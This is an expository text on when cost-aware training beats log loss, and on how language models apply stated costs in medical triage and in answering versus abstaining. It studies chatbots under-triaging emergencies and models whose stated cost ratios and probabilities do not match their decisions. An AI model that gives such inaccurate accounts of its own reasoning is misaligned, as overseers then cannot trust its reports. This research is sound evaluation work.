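Letting costs change a model's predictions makes sense only if the decisions improve. Log loss already leads to the best decisions when data are unlimited and the family of models is correctly specified, meaning that it contains the true probabilities. Limited data usually favour fitting with log loss, and misspecification favours training on costs, so the choice depends on which problem is larger.

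### Learning from every observation

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a small example of the first problem. A measurement x lies between −1 and 1, and acting is worthwhile whenever x is below zero. The model must estimate this switching point from noisy records of the cost of acting. Least squares uses every recorded cost, while training directly on decision cost gives two candidate switching points the same loss if no observation lies between them.

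Hu and colleagues simulated 500 datasets at each of many sizes, from 32 to 2,048 cases. Regret, the extra loss from imperfect decisions, fell roughly as 1/n with least squares and as 1/n^(2/3) with direct training, where n is the number of cases. At those rates, cutting regret by 99% takes 100 times as much data with least squares and 1,000 times as much with direct training.

They prove a general version for problems with linear costs and a correctly specified family. Suppose the chance that the best two options differ by less than some small amount δ is proportional to δ^α, so that a larger α means fewer near-ties. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bounds on the extra cost shrink as

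$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}\ \text{(ordinary fitting)}, \qquad n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}\ \text{(direct training)}.$$

The example has α = 1. At α = 0, with no limit on near-ties, both bounds shrink as 1/√n and the advantage disappears.

### A shop that assumes the wrong spread

A shop must order stock before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 5, so the best order is the amount that demand stays below five times in six. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, that amount is 3.97.

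*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) uses this problem with the same two costs. A version with one product shows the effect of misspecification. Suppose the shop's model fixes the standard deviation at 5 and estimates only the mean. Training with log loss estimates the mean correctly at 3, and the shop orders 7.84 units. Training on cost gets the order right by lowering the estimated mean to −0.87. Demand can't be negative, so that estimate is useless as a forecast, but the shop saves about 3.3 per period.

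When the mistake is less extreme, the better method depends on how much data there is. The table gives the approximate extra cost per period compared with the best order.

| Assumed standard deviation (true value 1) | Log loss, 50 records | Direct training, 50 records | Log loss, 5,000 records | Direct training, 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.0069 | 0.0003 |
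| 1.2 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.0003 |

In the first row, log loss does better because the average of past demand is easier to estimate than the level that demand stays below five times in six. With 50 records, log loss still does better when the assumed spread is 10% too large, but not when it is 20% too large. With 5,000 records, an error of about 2% is enough to reverse the ranking, because more data reduce the sampling noise but do not correct the wrong assumption.

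Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, in large samples from a correctly specified family, ordinary fitting is no more likely than training directly on cost to exceed any given level of extra cost. When the family is misspecified, each method's extra cost approaches a constant as the sample grows, and the constant for ordinary fitting is at least as large as the one for training on cost. Their experiments used five products, between 10 and 50 records and 50 repetitions. The misspecified model assumed standard deviations from 5 down to 1 when all the true ones were 1, and it had a single parameter for all five products, so training on cost could only partly compensate. Training on cost still did better than ordinary fitting. Choosing each order from past costs, without any model of demand, did better than both, although it had been the worst method when the model was correct.

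Taken literally, the large-sample result implies that even a tiny misspecification reverses the ranking. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) replace this abrupt switch with a gradual one in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They measure how much worse the decision from log loss would be than the one from direct training if both had unlimited data. In the shop example, this gap is 0.007 when the assumed standard deviation is 1.1. They prove that when the gap is small, ordinary fitting can still be less likely to produce very large losses in a finite sample.

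*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the misspecification with the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√n. Ordinary fitting does better if the misspecification is much smaller than the noise, and direct training does better if it is much larger. When they are of similar size, direct training has less bias and more variance, and neither method is always better. The kind of misspecification also matters, because some errors in a model hardly affect its decisions, including any that a small change in its own parameters could imitate. A developer can't measure the misspecification without knowing the truth, so the practical test is to fit the model both ways and compare how well the resulting decisions turn out on held-out cases.

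### Benchmarks and mixed losses

A developer with a misspecified model can also choose a more flexible one. Hu and colleagues tested this on a simulated 5-by-5 road grid with 40 segments, whose average travel costs were fifth-degree polynomials of five measurements. They compared least squares with SPO+, the convex substitute for decision regret, in three families of models. In the family that contained the true polynomials, least squares led to better routes. With linear models, SPO+ did better, but its routes were still poor. With a flexible kernel method, least squares came close to its results in the correct family and again beat SPO+. The optimiser may explain part of SPO+'s worse performance with the kernel method, because training was so slow that they had to use a rougher procedure above 500 cases.

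This result weakens the case for decision-focused learning wherever a flexible model is feasible. In *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, Wan and Liu (2026) propose a decision-focused method but read the theory as suggesting that such methods are mainly useful under misspecification. Their method takes little enough computation to try whether or not the model is misspecified. It rescales each list of actual costs to length 1, weights the case by the original length, and fits by least squares, with no optimiser in the training loop.

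For the emergency clinic at a 10:1 cost ratio, the costs of referring and not referring are (0, 10) for a patient with an emergency and (1, 0) for one without. If the probability of an emergency is 0.12, the method predicts a rescaled cost of 0.42 for referring and 0.58 for not referring, so the clinic correctly refers the patient. The method needs the weighting to preserve the cost ratio and the rescaling to avoid counting it twice. With only two actions, the method amounts to a cost-weighted Brier score and gives the same distorted probability as weighted log loss.

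*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of mixing the two losses on five tasks, using networks with one hidden layer and ten runs per method. In the knapsack tasks, a model predicts the values of items and an optimiser picks the best selection that fits within a limit. In the advertising tasks, the model predicts click rates and the optimiser chooses websites. The harder version of the advertising task adds 500 random click rates that are irrelevant to the decision. A score of 0 means the best possible decision, and a score of 1 is a reference point for a very bad one.

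| Training loss | Knapsack, equal weights | Knapsack, varied weights | Advertising | Advertising, harder | Share portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.258 | 0.360 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Decision only | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.517 |
| Half of each | 0.065 | 0.219 | 0.380 | 0.533 | 0.512 |
| Mixed by direction | 0.066 | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.278 | 0.504 |

Training on decisions helps most in the advertising tasks, where a small network would otherwise use much of its capacity on irrelevant click rates. It makes almost no difference for the share portfolio. The equal mixture of the two losses helps little in advertising because the gradient of the prediction loss is often about 100 times as large as that of the decision loss, and the two often point in conflicting directions, so their sum mostly follows the prediction loss. The last method scales both gradients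 to the same length, then moves in the direction halfway between them.

Jeon and colleagues label the spread of their results as standard errors, but the figures are probably standard deviations. They report a spread of 0.318 for prediction-only training on the first knapsack task, and ten scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard error above 0.17. If the figures are standard deviations, the directional mixture beats decision-only training on the harder advertising task by a little over two standard errors. The comparison supports using both losses in small networks, but it doesn't include a larger network trained only to predict, which did well in the route experiment.

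Decision-focused training may also work better when conditions change over time. In a simulated knapsack task where the model updated after every round, Capitaine and colleagues found that their decision-focused methods beat both prediction-focused training and SPO+, whether or not the environment changed.

Evidence from medicine points towards ordinary training, though less directly. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net Benefit, Calibration, Threshold Selection, and Training Objectives for Algorithmic Fairness in Healthcare*, built models of ten-year cardiovascular risk to guide statin prescriptions. Adding fairness penalties to the training loss typically gave no patient group more net benefit than training the model in the ordinary way and then choosing thresholds that accounted for its calibration. The penalties encouraged similar performance across groups and did not target the consequences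 of decisions, so the results don't rule out a gain from a consequence-weighted loss.

Even when a developer knows which score matters, training on it may not be the best way to improve it. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) studied assessors, which are models that predict how well another system will do on a given case. To predict a classifier's quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, they trained one assessor on that score and another on the log score, then converted the second assessor's predictions to quadratic scores. The second assessor ranked cases better on 8 of 10 datasets. Training on a substitute measure also helped predict squared errors, perhaps because a few outliers dominate those errors and the substitute reduces their influence.

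The study is only loosely related to training a clinical predictor. Its assessors learned to predict the log score as a number rather than to fit probabilities by log loss, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues judged them by rank correlation, which cannot detect miscalibration. But the study does show that a few extreme values can make a score a poor training target.

### Example weights in large networks

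Weighted log loss has a further problem in networks large enough to fit every training case. Byrd and Lipton (2019) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the weights affected a network early in training but that the effect faded as training continued.

We can see why with two patients, one with an emergency at x = 1 and one without at x = −1. The model's log-odds are ax + b. If the emergency has a weight of 10 and the slope a is large, the weighted loss is lowest when b is about ½ ln 10, or 1.15. The boundary between acting and not acting is at x = −b/a, which is about −0.23 when a = 5 and −0.023 when a = 50. Since the model separates the two patients perfectly, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so continued training moves the boundary back towards zero, where it would have been without the weight.

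Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Neither gives the developer clear control over the strength of that effect. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of log loss, which falls exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Losses that fall more slowly keep the weights effective. If the loss in the example fell as one over the log-odds in favour of the correct answer, the boundary would stay at −0.52 however steep the slope became. Weights can work in large networks, but the developer has to check that they still affect the finished model's decisions.

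### Rare and severe errors

Cost-aware training seems most attractive when an error is rare and disastrous, but those are also the errors with the least data. Suppose an event has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 and a dataset contains n = 20,000 independent cases. The expected number of events is two, and the relative standard error of the observed frequency is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71.$$

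There is a 14% chance that the dataset contains no events. The estimated cost is the estimated frequency multiplied by a known cost per event, so both estimates have the same relative error of 71%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 100 events, or a million cases.

This much noise can easily lead a developer to choose the wrong rule. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed event has a loss of 10,000. Rule A acts on 30% of cases and catches 90% of events, while rule B acts on a third of those cases and catches 60% of events. Rule A is better, with an expected loss per case of 0.40 compared with 0.50 for B. But in a dataset of 20,000 cases, A causes about 4,000 more false alarms, so its measured loss is lower only if the data include at least one event that A catches and B misses. The expected number of such events is 0.6, so there is a 55% chance that the data contain none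 and B looks better. With a million cases, the chance that B looks better falls to about 2%.

Training directly on consequence-weighted loss means choosing among a vast number of such rules using the same two events. Training with log loss provides no extra events, but a model of probabilities can also learn from milder, more common versions of the same problem, and the user can add the severity afterwards. The calculation therefore favours log loss for small datasets.

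That advantage depends on the model being able to represent the small risks. If a model gives an event a probability of 1 in 100,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000, its average log loss rises by only 0.00014. Training will leave that error in a limited model if doing so slightly improves its predictions on common cases. A cost-aware loss could prevent this when there are hundreds of recorded events. Finding more events helps both approaches. A hospital could gather 200 past emergencies from its archives, add a sample of other patients, and correct the model's odds for how the cases were sampled.

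### From small predictors to language models

The models in these comparisons are far smaller than a language model. Several are linear, the shop's model has one parameter, and the networks in the mixed-loss study have 10 to 500 hidden units. Misspecification should matter most in small models, so their gains from decision-focused learning probably overstate what a large model would gain on a well-recorded outcome. Log loss is hardest to beat when the model family is very flexible and training data is plentiful, as when a language model learns to predict ordinary text from trillions of tokens.

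Those conditions don't hold for every use of a language model. If a developer fine-tunes one on a few hundred labelled patients, sampling noise is large, and repeated passes over the same patients could make the example weights lose their effect. The weights should keep more of their effect in pretraining, where the model trains on most passages only a few times and cannot fit them all perfectly. Reinforcement learning avoids this fading because the model keeps generating new answers, and a harmful mistake keeps lowering the reward. But a mistake that the model makes once in 10,000 answers will rarely appear during training, so estimates of the harm it causes will still be noisy.

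The results that favour ordinary fitting also assume an exact optimiser, which always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the fitted model. If a language model has to choose the action itself and weighs the losses badly, better probabilities will not improve its actions. Training it on the loss from its actions could then help even if its predictions were already as good as the data allow.

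## Diagnosis and triage: whether language models act on stated costs

A clinic that gets a probability from a language model can apply its own threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital usually gets only a recommendation, so the model has to weigh the costs itself. The earlier patient, with a true risk of 0.12, should go to hospital at a cost ratio of 10:1. The table shows three ways the model could wrongly advise the patient to stay home.

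| Failure | Model's probability | Cost ratio it applies | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | 0.03 | 10:1 | 0.091 |
| Wrong costs | 0.12 | 1:1 | 0.5 |
| Action that does not follow | 0.12 | 10:1 | 0.091 |

In the last row, the model has the right probability and the right costs but still keeps the patient at home. A developer can correct a wrong probability by recalibrating it and wrong costs by stating the right ones in the prompt. If the action does not follow from the probability and costs, the developer has to train the model to decide properly or have ordinary software apply the threshold. A developer whose test records only the recommendation cannot tell which remedy to use.

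### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how urgently the chatbot told users to seek care. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone else had offered an opinion about the symptoms. For each of the resulting 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians set the correct answer, or two neighbouring answers if either was reasonable.

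In 64 of the messages, the only correct answer was the emergency department. ChatGPT Health gave that answer 31 times (48%) and told the other 33 patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of 128 patients who could have stayed at home, it told 83 to seek care but sent none to the emergency department.

The 64 emergencies are 16 versions each of only four case descriptions, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In one explanation, the chatbot noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried 128 messages about strokes and other textbook emergencies, and the chatbot under-triaged none of them. The 52% miss rate is therefore good evidence of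 a problem with these two conditions, but a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would miss emergencies in general.

OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates the model.

### Recovering a cost ratio from decisions

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the same messages to ask whether such misses come from poor diagnosis or from the wrong costs. They set aside 384 cases in which the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or an urgent appointment, which left 576 cases, including the 64 emergencies. In the remaining cases, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily.

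They then put each case to several models in separate conversations. In one, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. In another, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. If a model refers patients when its stated probability is 0.25 or more, and not otherwise, it acts as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm (0.75/0.25), so its implied cost ratio is 3.

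Real decisions do not switch so cleanly, so the method fits a curve to them. Economists use the same kind of curve, a logit choice model, to infer what people value from what they choose:

$$\Pr(\text{refer}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[\,p\,C_{miss}-(1-p)\,C_{FA}\,]\big)}.$$

The square brackets contain the expected cost of not referring minus the expected cost of referring. With C_miss at 30 and C_FA at 10, the model refers 12% of patients when it states a probability of 0.20, half at 0.25 and 88% at 0.30. Doubling both costs makes the curve steeper but leaves its midpoint at 0.25. The fit therefore identifies the ratio of the costs, while their size only reflects how consistently the model follows the threshold.

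The implied ratio depends on the model's stated probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose half of the patients to whom a model assigns a 0.25 probability of an emergency actually have one. The implied ratio is still 3:1, but the model keeps patients at home until their true risk reaches 50%, as a well-calibrated model would with a ratio of 1:1. A developer who looked only at the implied ratio would think the model more cautious than it is.

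### How much of the under-triage the costs explain

Without any instruction about costs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. A model that caught only 94% and had a 28% false-alarm rate would miss about 4 emergencies and make 143 unnecessary referrals, compared with 33 misses and about 51 unnecessary referrals for ChatGPT Health. That model would still have a lower total cost than ChatGPT Health if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

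The models' stated probabilities ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. GPT-5-mini, the small model that ChatGPT Health used at the time of the test, was among them. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that an implicit preference against over-referral, more than weak diagnosis, explains much of the reported under-triage.

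That conclusion goes further than the results support. Changing the cost ratio moves a system along its ROC curve, which plots the share of emergencies caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. ChatGPT Health falls below GPT-5-mini's curve. If a curve passes through the point where 48% of emergencies are caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, the area under it (AUROC) is at most about 0.95, and only if the curve jumps to 100% immediately afterwards. A model with an AUROC of 0.95 and a more typical curve would catch roughly 85% at that false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold alone cannot make up such a large difference. Either ChatGPT Health's actions did not follow from its probabilities, or those probabilities were worse than the ones GPT-5-mini gives when asked directly.

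The chatbot's other errors also fit poorly with a policy of avoiding unnecessary care, since it recommended a doctor's visit to 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect a bias toward the middle of the triage scale, which would explain both kinds of error.

Yamin and colleagues give two caveats. First, the gap below the curve may mean that ChatGPT Health did not act on a single consistent cost ratio. The gap was much smaller on an expanded set of 1,248 cases, which adds textbook emergencies and counts the uncertain cases as emergencies. Second, they could not reproduce ChatGPT Health, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt or settings. GPT-5-mini's decisions matched ChatGPT Health's published decisions more often than any other model's, but GPT-5-mini answered a yes-or-no question, while ChatGPT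 Health chose from four levels of urgency.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares newer models on questions about breathing problems and shows why it helps to look at both kinds of error. Out of 150 responses each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 and over-triaged 8, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 20 and over-triaged 11. If Grok differed only in giving less weight to misses, it should have over-triaged less often than ChatGPT. Grok's higher over-triage count could be chance, but there is no sign of a trade-off. Grok probably estimated the risks less well or used its estimates less consistently.

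### Seven stated cost ratios

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models would adopt costs stated in a prompt. They used six models, each at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. They gave these 18 configurations seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, which correspond to thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.0099. At 10:1, for example, they told the model that a missed emergency had a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1, and instructed it to minimise the expected cost.

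With no costs in the prompt, the implied ratios were moderately to strongly weighted towards avoiding misses. They also changed with the reasoning setting, so a developer who lowers that setting to save money could unintentionally change how many patients the system sends to hospital.

Stating the costs usually moved decisions in the right direction. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so only when they could reason first, and otherwise hardly changed their thresholds. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their thresholds at every reasoning setting, but by too little, especially at ratios of 1:10 and 100:1.

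The effect of such a damped response depends on the patient's risk. If a model told to use a ratio of 100:1 acts as if it were 20:1, its threshold is 0.048 instead of 0.0099. It still makes the right decision for a patient with a risk of 0.20, but it wrongly keeps a patient with a risk of 0.03 at home, at an expected cost of 3 instead of 0.97.

Results were similar when the models were given the threshold itself instead of the two costs, so the difficulty is unlikely to be mainly in calculating 1/11 from a ratio of 10:1. A single threshold on the model's own probabilities generally matched 80% to 100% of decisions. At the extremes, the Claude models erred mainly by acting on the wrong costs, not by deciding erratically.

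### Poor calibration and local thresholds

Yamin and colleagues also found most of the models poorly calibrated. They suggest that a hospital review a modest sample of its own cases and choose the threshold on the model's stated probabilities that minimizes total cost. If 9.1% of patients assigned a probability of 0.30 have an emergency, a hospital with a cost ratio of 10:1 should start referring patients at 0.30. It could apply that threshold in software or get a similar result by telling the model to use a ratio of 2.3:1.

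Software is the better choice when the model gives a usable probability. A prompt with an adjusted ratio works only as well as the model follows it, and a clinician could mistake the 2.3 for the hospital's actual policy. Either way, the hospital needs its own cases, because the 11% share of emergencies in the triage test reflects how physicians designed the set, and Yamin and colleagues chose their best thresholds on the same cases they used to evaluate them.

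Asking a chatbot how confident it is in its recommendation does not replace asking it for the probability of an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 under-triaged emergencies, so no threshold on the ratings could have identified the misses.

### Answers that change with the format

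The answer format can also change a model's recommendation. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 original case descriptions to six leading models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. With the same cases rewritten in a patient's own words, the rate was 50% when the models answered in free text and 21% when they answered with a single letter.

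The scorers classed every free-text miss as a recommendation for care within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The two-action cost table does not include this advice, which can be better than either action if the patient can take the readings quickly. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated this advice safe. The physician also disagreed with the benchmark's requirement that the asthma patient go to the emergency department immediately.

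In other cases, the format seems to have changed the recommendation itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time in free text and never when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended it every time in free text but only 4 times by letter, and two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The patient and the consequences of a mistake were identical, so the format should not have mattered. The researchers caution that their main comparison cannot fully separate a change in advice from a change in how the scorers classified it.

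*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) looked for the cause inside smaller open models. Multiple-choice answers raised accuracy in some of the models and lowered it in one with 4 billion parameters. Reassigning the letters to different urgency levels restored that model's free-text accuracy, which suggests that the letters themselves had influenced its choice.

### The costs models report

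In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can find out a model's cost ratio by asking for it. The four areas of diagnosis were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. They used GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all older than most of the models in the triage test. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

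The choice model is the same as before, with deferring added as a third action at a fixed cost. The fit finds the costs that best explain the language model's choices, given its stated probabilities. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked each language model what the costs should be. The table shows how often the actual decision was the best one under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
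|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The models often reported a higher ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost than their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient instead of the condition in general did not reliably help. Yamin and colleagues take this as evidence that models cannot describe their own costs accurately. But the models were asked what the costs "should be", so they may instead have failed to act on the costs they recommended. Either way, a developer should not rely on the reported ratio to predict what the model will do.

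The figures in the last column have some advantage because the researchers fitted those costs to the same decisions. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring describes that behaviour well even if the models ignore their probabilities. High agreement therefore doesn't always mean that a model is weighing risks.

Stating a cost function in the prompt had mixed results. The researchers counted a response as on target if the implied ratio moved between 80% and 120% of the way from its starting point to the requested ratio, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a model that starts at 2:1 and should move to 8:1, the on-target range is about 6:1 to 10.6:1. GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target most often, but it moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved in the wrong direction in 25%. DeepSeek R1 moved in the wrong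 direction most often, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot.

Giving a model a better probability also changed the costs it seemed to apply. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The researchers had predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its probabilities became correct and its implied costs stayed the same. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the implied costs could change too, but that calculation uses costs fitted to the new decisions. A developer who corrects a model's probabilities should therefore check its decisions again.

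### Whether the stated probability drives the decision

An implied cost ratio is meaningful only if the model acts on the probability it states. An earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), provides two tests of this. First, once we know the stated probability, the model's decision should give us no further information about whether the patient is ill. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should move towards the actions that suit an ill patient.

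Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability of illness for each of 200 patients and refers half of them. If 45 of the referred patients and 15 of the others turn out to be ill, the stated probability is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 are ill. But the referred patients had a 45% risk and the others a 15% risk, so the decisions contain information that the stated probability lacks. A clinic that applied its own threshold to 0.30 would treat all 200 alike and could make worse decisions than the model. Yamin and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy in the models they tested, but it was small for the strongest ones. Rounding could produce some of it, if a model gives 0.30 to patients whose risks it can partly tell apart.

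More recent evidence suggests that the most capable models act quite consistently on a single belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision given a threshold, a cost ratio or the odds of a bet. A threshold of one third, a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2:1 odds all call for the same decision.

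Smolin and Wilder estimated one hidden number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. They also remained accurate when the method was fitted on two of the three ways of stating the decision and tested on the third. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. A model can act consistently on a wrong belief, however, and if that belief underestimates the risk, the model will miss emergencies.

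### Training small models to apply costs

Many organisations use small models because they are cheaper or because their data has to stay on site. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tested six such models, with between 2 billion and 12 billion parameters, on ten cases from each of 20 public datasets in areas such as medicine, lending and machine maintenance. They presented each case at five cost ratios and in eight framings.

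The framings describe the same choice in different terms. At a threshold of 1/11, one framing is a bet that risks 100 to win 1,000 if the event happens. Another is a choice between receiving 100 for certain and receiving 1,100 only if the event happens. In both, the model should choose the uncertain option when the event's probability is at least 1/11.

The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then started a new conversation that included the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. This let them measure separately whether the costs changed the probability and whether the decision followed from the probability. Suppose a model first gives a student a 5% risk of dropping out, then says 15% after reading that a missed dropout is ten times as bad as unnecessary support, and chooses to intervene.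 The decision follows from the 15%, but the probability should have stayed the same because the evidence about the student did not change. The costs have therefore affected the decision twice, once through the probability and once through the threshold for intervening.

Both failures were common. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Larger models did hardly any better. The models' probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 on average after they saw the costs, beyond what random variation between answers would explain. Written reasoning cut contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for the three strongest models, but the rate for the smaller ones was still 15% to 50%.

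The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that follows from it under the costs stated in the prompt. The training loss was ordinary log loss on the answer text. The models could therefore learn to apply whatever costs they were given, without distorting their probabilities to suit one cost ratio. But the examples did not include actual outcomes, so a model that underestimated a risk would learn to act consistently on the underestimate.

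Fine-tuning on short answers reduced contradictory decisions in every model. For five of the six, the error rate in areas absent from the training data was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar areas. The models did worse on new framings. When the researchers left a whole class of framings out of the training data, such as both kinds of bet, the error rate on that class was still 16% to 43%. Fine-tuning on written reasoning brought errors below 2% for the three strongest models on familiar framings. But on new classes of framing, three of the six models did worse than they had with written reasoning before any fine-tuning. Part of what the models learned was how to handle particular descriptions of a payoff, rather than a general rule for comparing expected costs.

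The stability of the probabilities showed the opposite pattern. After fine-tuning on short answers, the average shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. New framings increased it by at most 0.02, but new subject areas doubled or tripled it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on cardiac cases should therefore check whether the probabilities remain stable for other illnesses, and a developer who changes how the prompt describes costs should recheck the decisions.

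### When a cost is missing

The same study tested whether models can identify when they lack the information to decide. In half of the cases, the researchers replaced the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both with irrelevant sentences of similar length. In the student's case, the prompt still gave the cost of failing to prevent a dropout as 1,000, but a statement that the intervention would take about 45 minutes replaced the cost of unnecessary support. The decision threshold can't be calculated without both costs, so the correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

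Before fine-tuning and without written reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases, less than the 50% they would have scored by always answering that nothing was missing. Written reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%. After fine-tuning on short answers, one model reached 85% and the other five reached at least 93%.

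Models fine-tuned to spot missing costs still chose an action that contradicted their stated probability in 12% to 27% of cases where both costs were given. The researchers therefore combined two fine-tuned versions of each model. The first checks whether both costs are present and stops if one is missing. Otherwise, the second reasons about the decision in writing. For five of the six models, this system correctly identified the missing information, and made the right decision when nothing was missing, in 88% to 99% of cases.

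A hospital that already has both costs as numbers doesn't need the second model, because one line of code can compare a stated probability with the threshold and always choose the action that follows. Training a model to apply costs is more useful when they appear only in ordinary language, in a form the developer did not anticipate. The fine-tuned models also made the most mistakes in those cases.

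## Answering or abstaining when wrong answers are penalised

A language model that is unsure of an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. The choice has the same structure as the clinic's, with answering in place of referring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score from giving it is

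$$p-k(1-p),$$

which is at least 0 when

$$p\ \ge\ t=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This is the same threshold as the clinic's. A wrong answer corresponds to a false alarm, with a loss of k, and withholding a correct answer corresponds to a miss, with a loss of 1.

| Penalty k | Threshold t | Expected score of an answer with p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Answer |
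| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | Abstain |

### Why models guess

Accuracy gives wrong answers no penalty (k = 0), so the confidence threshold for answering is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive to guess is a large part of why language models still state plausible falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

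Their explanation starts with pretraining. If the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, a model that minimises log loss should spread its probability over all possible dates. That is a sound forecast, but any single date the model generates will almost certainly be wrong.

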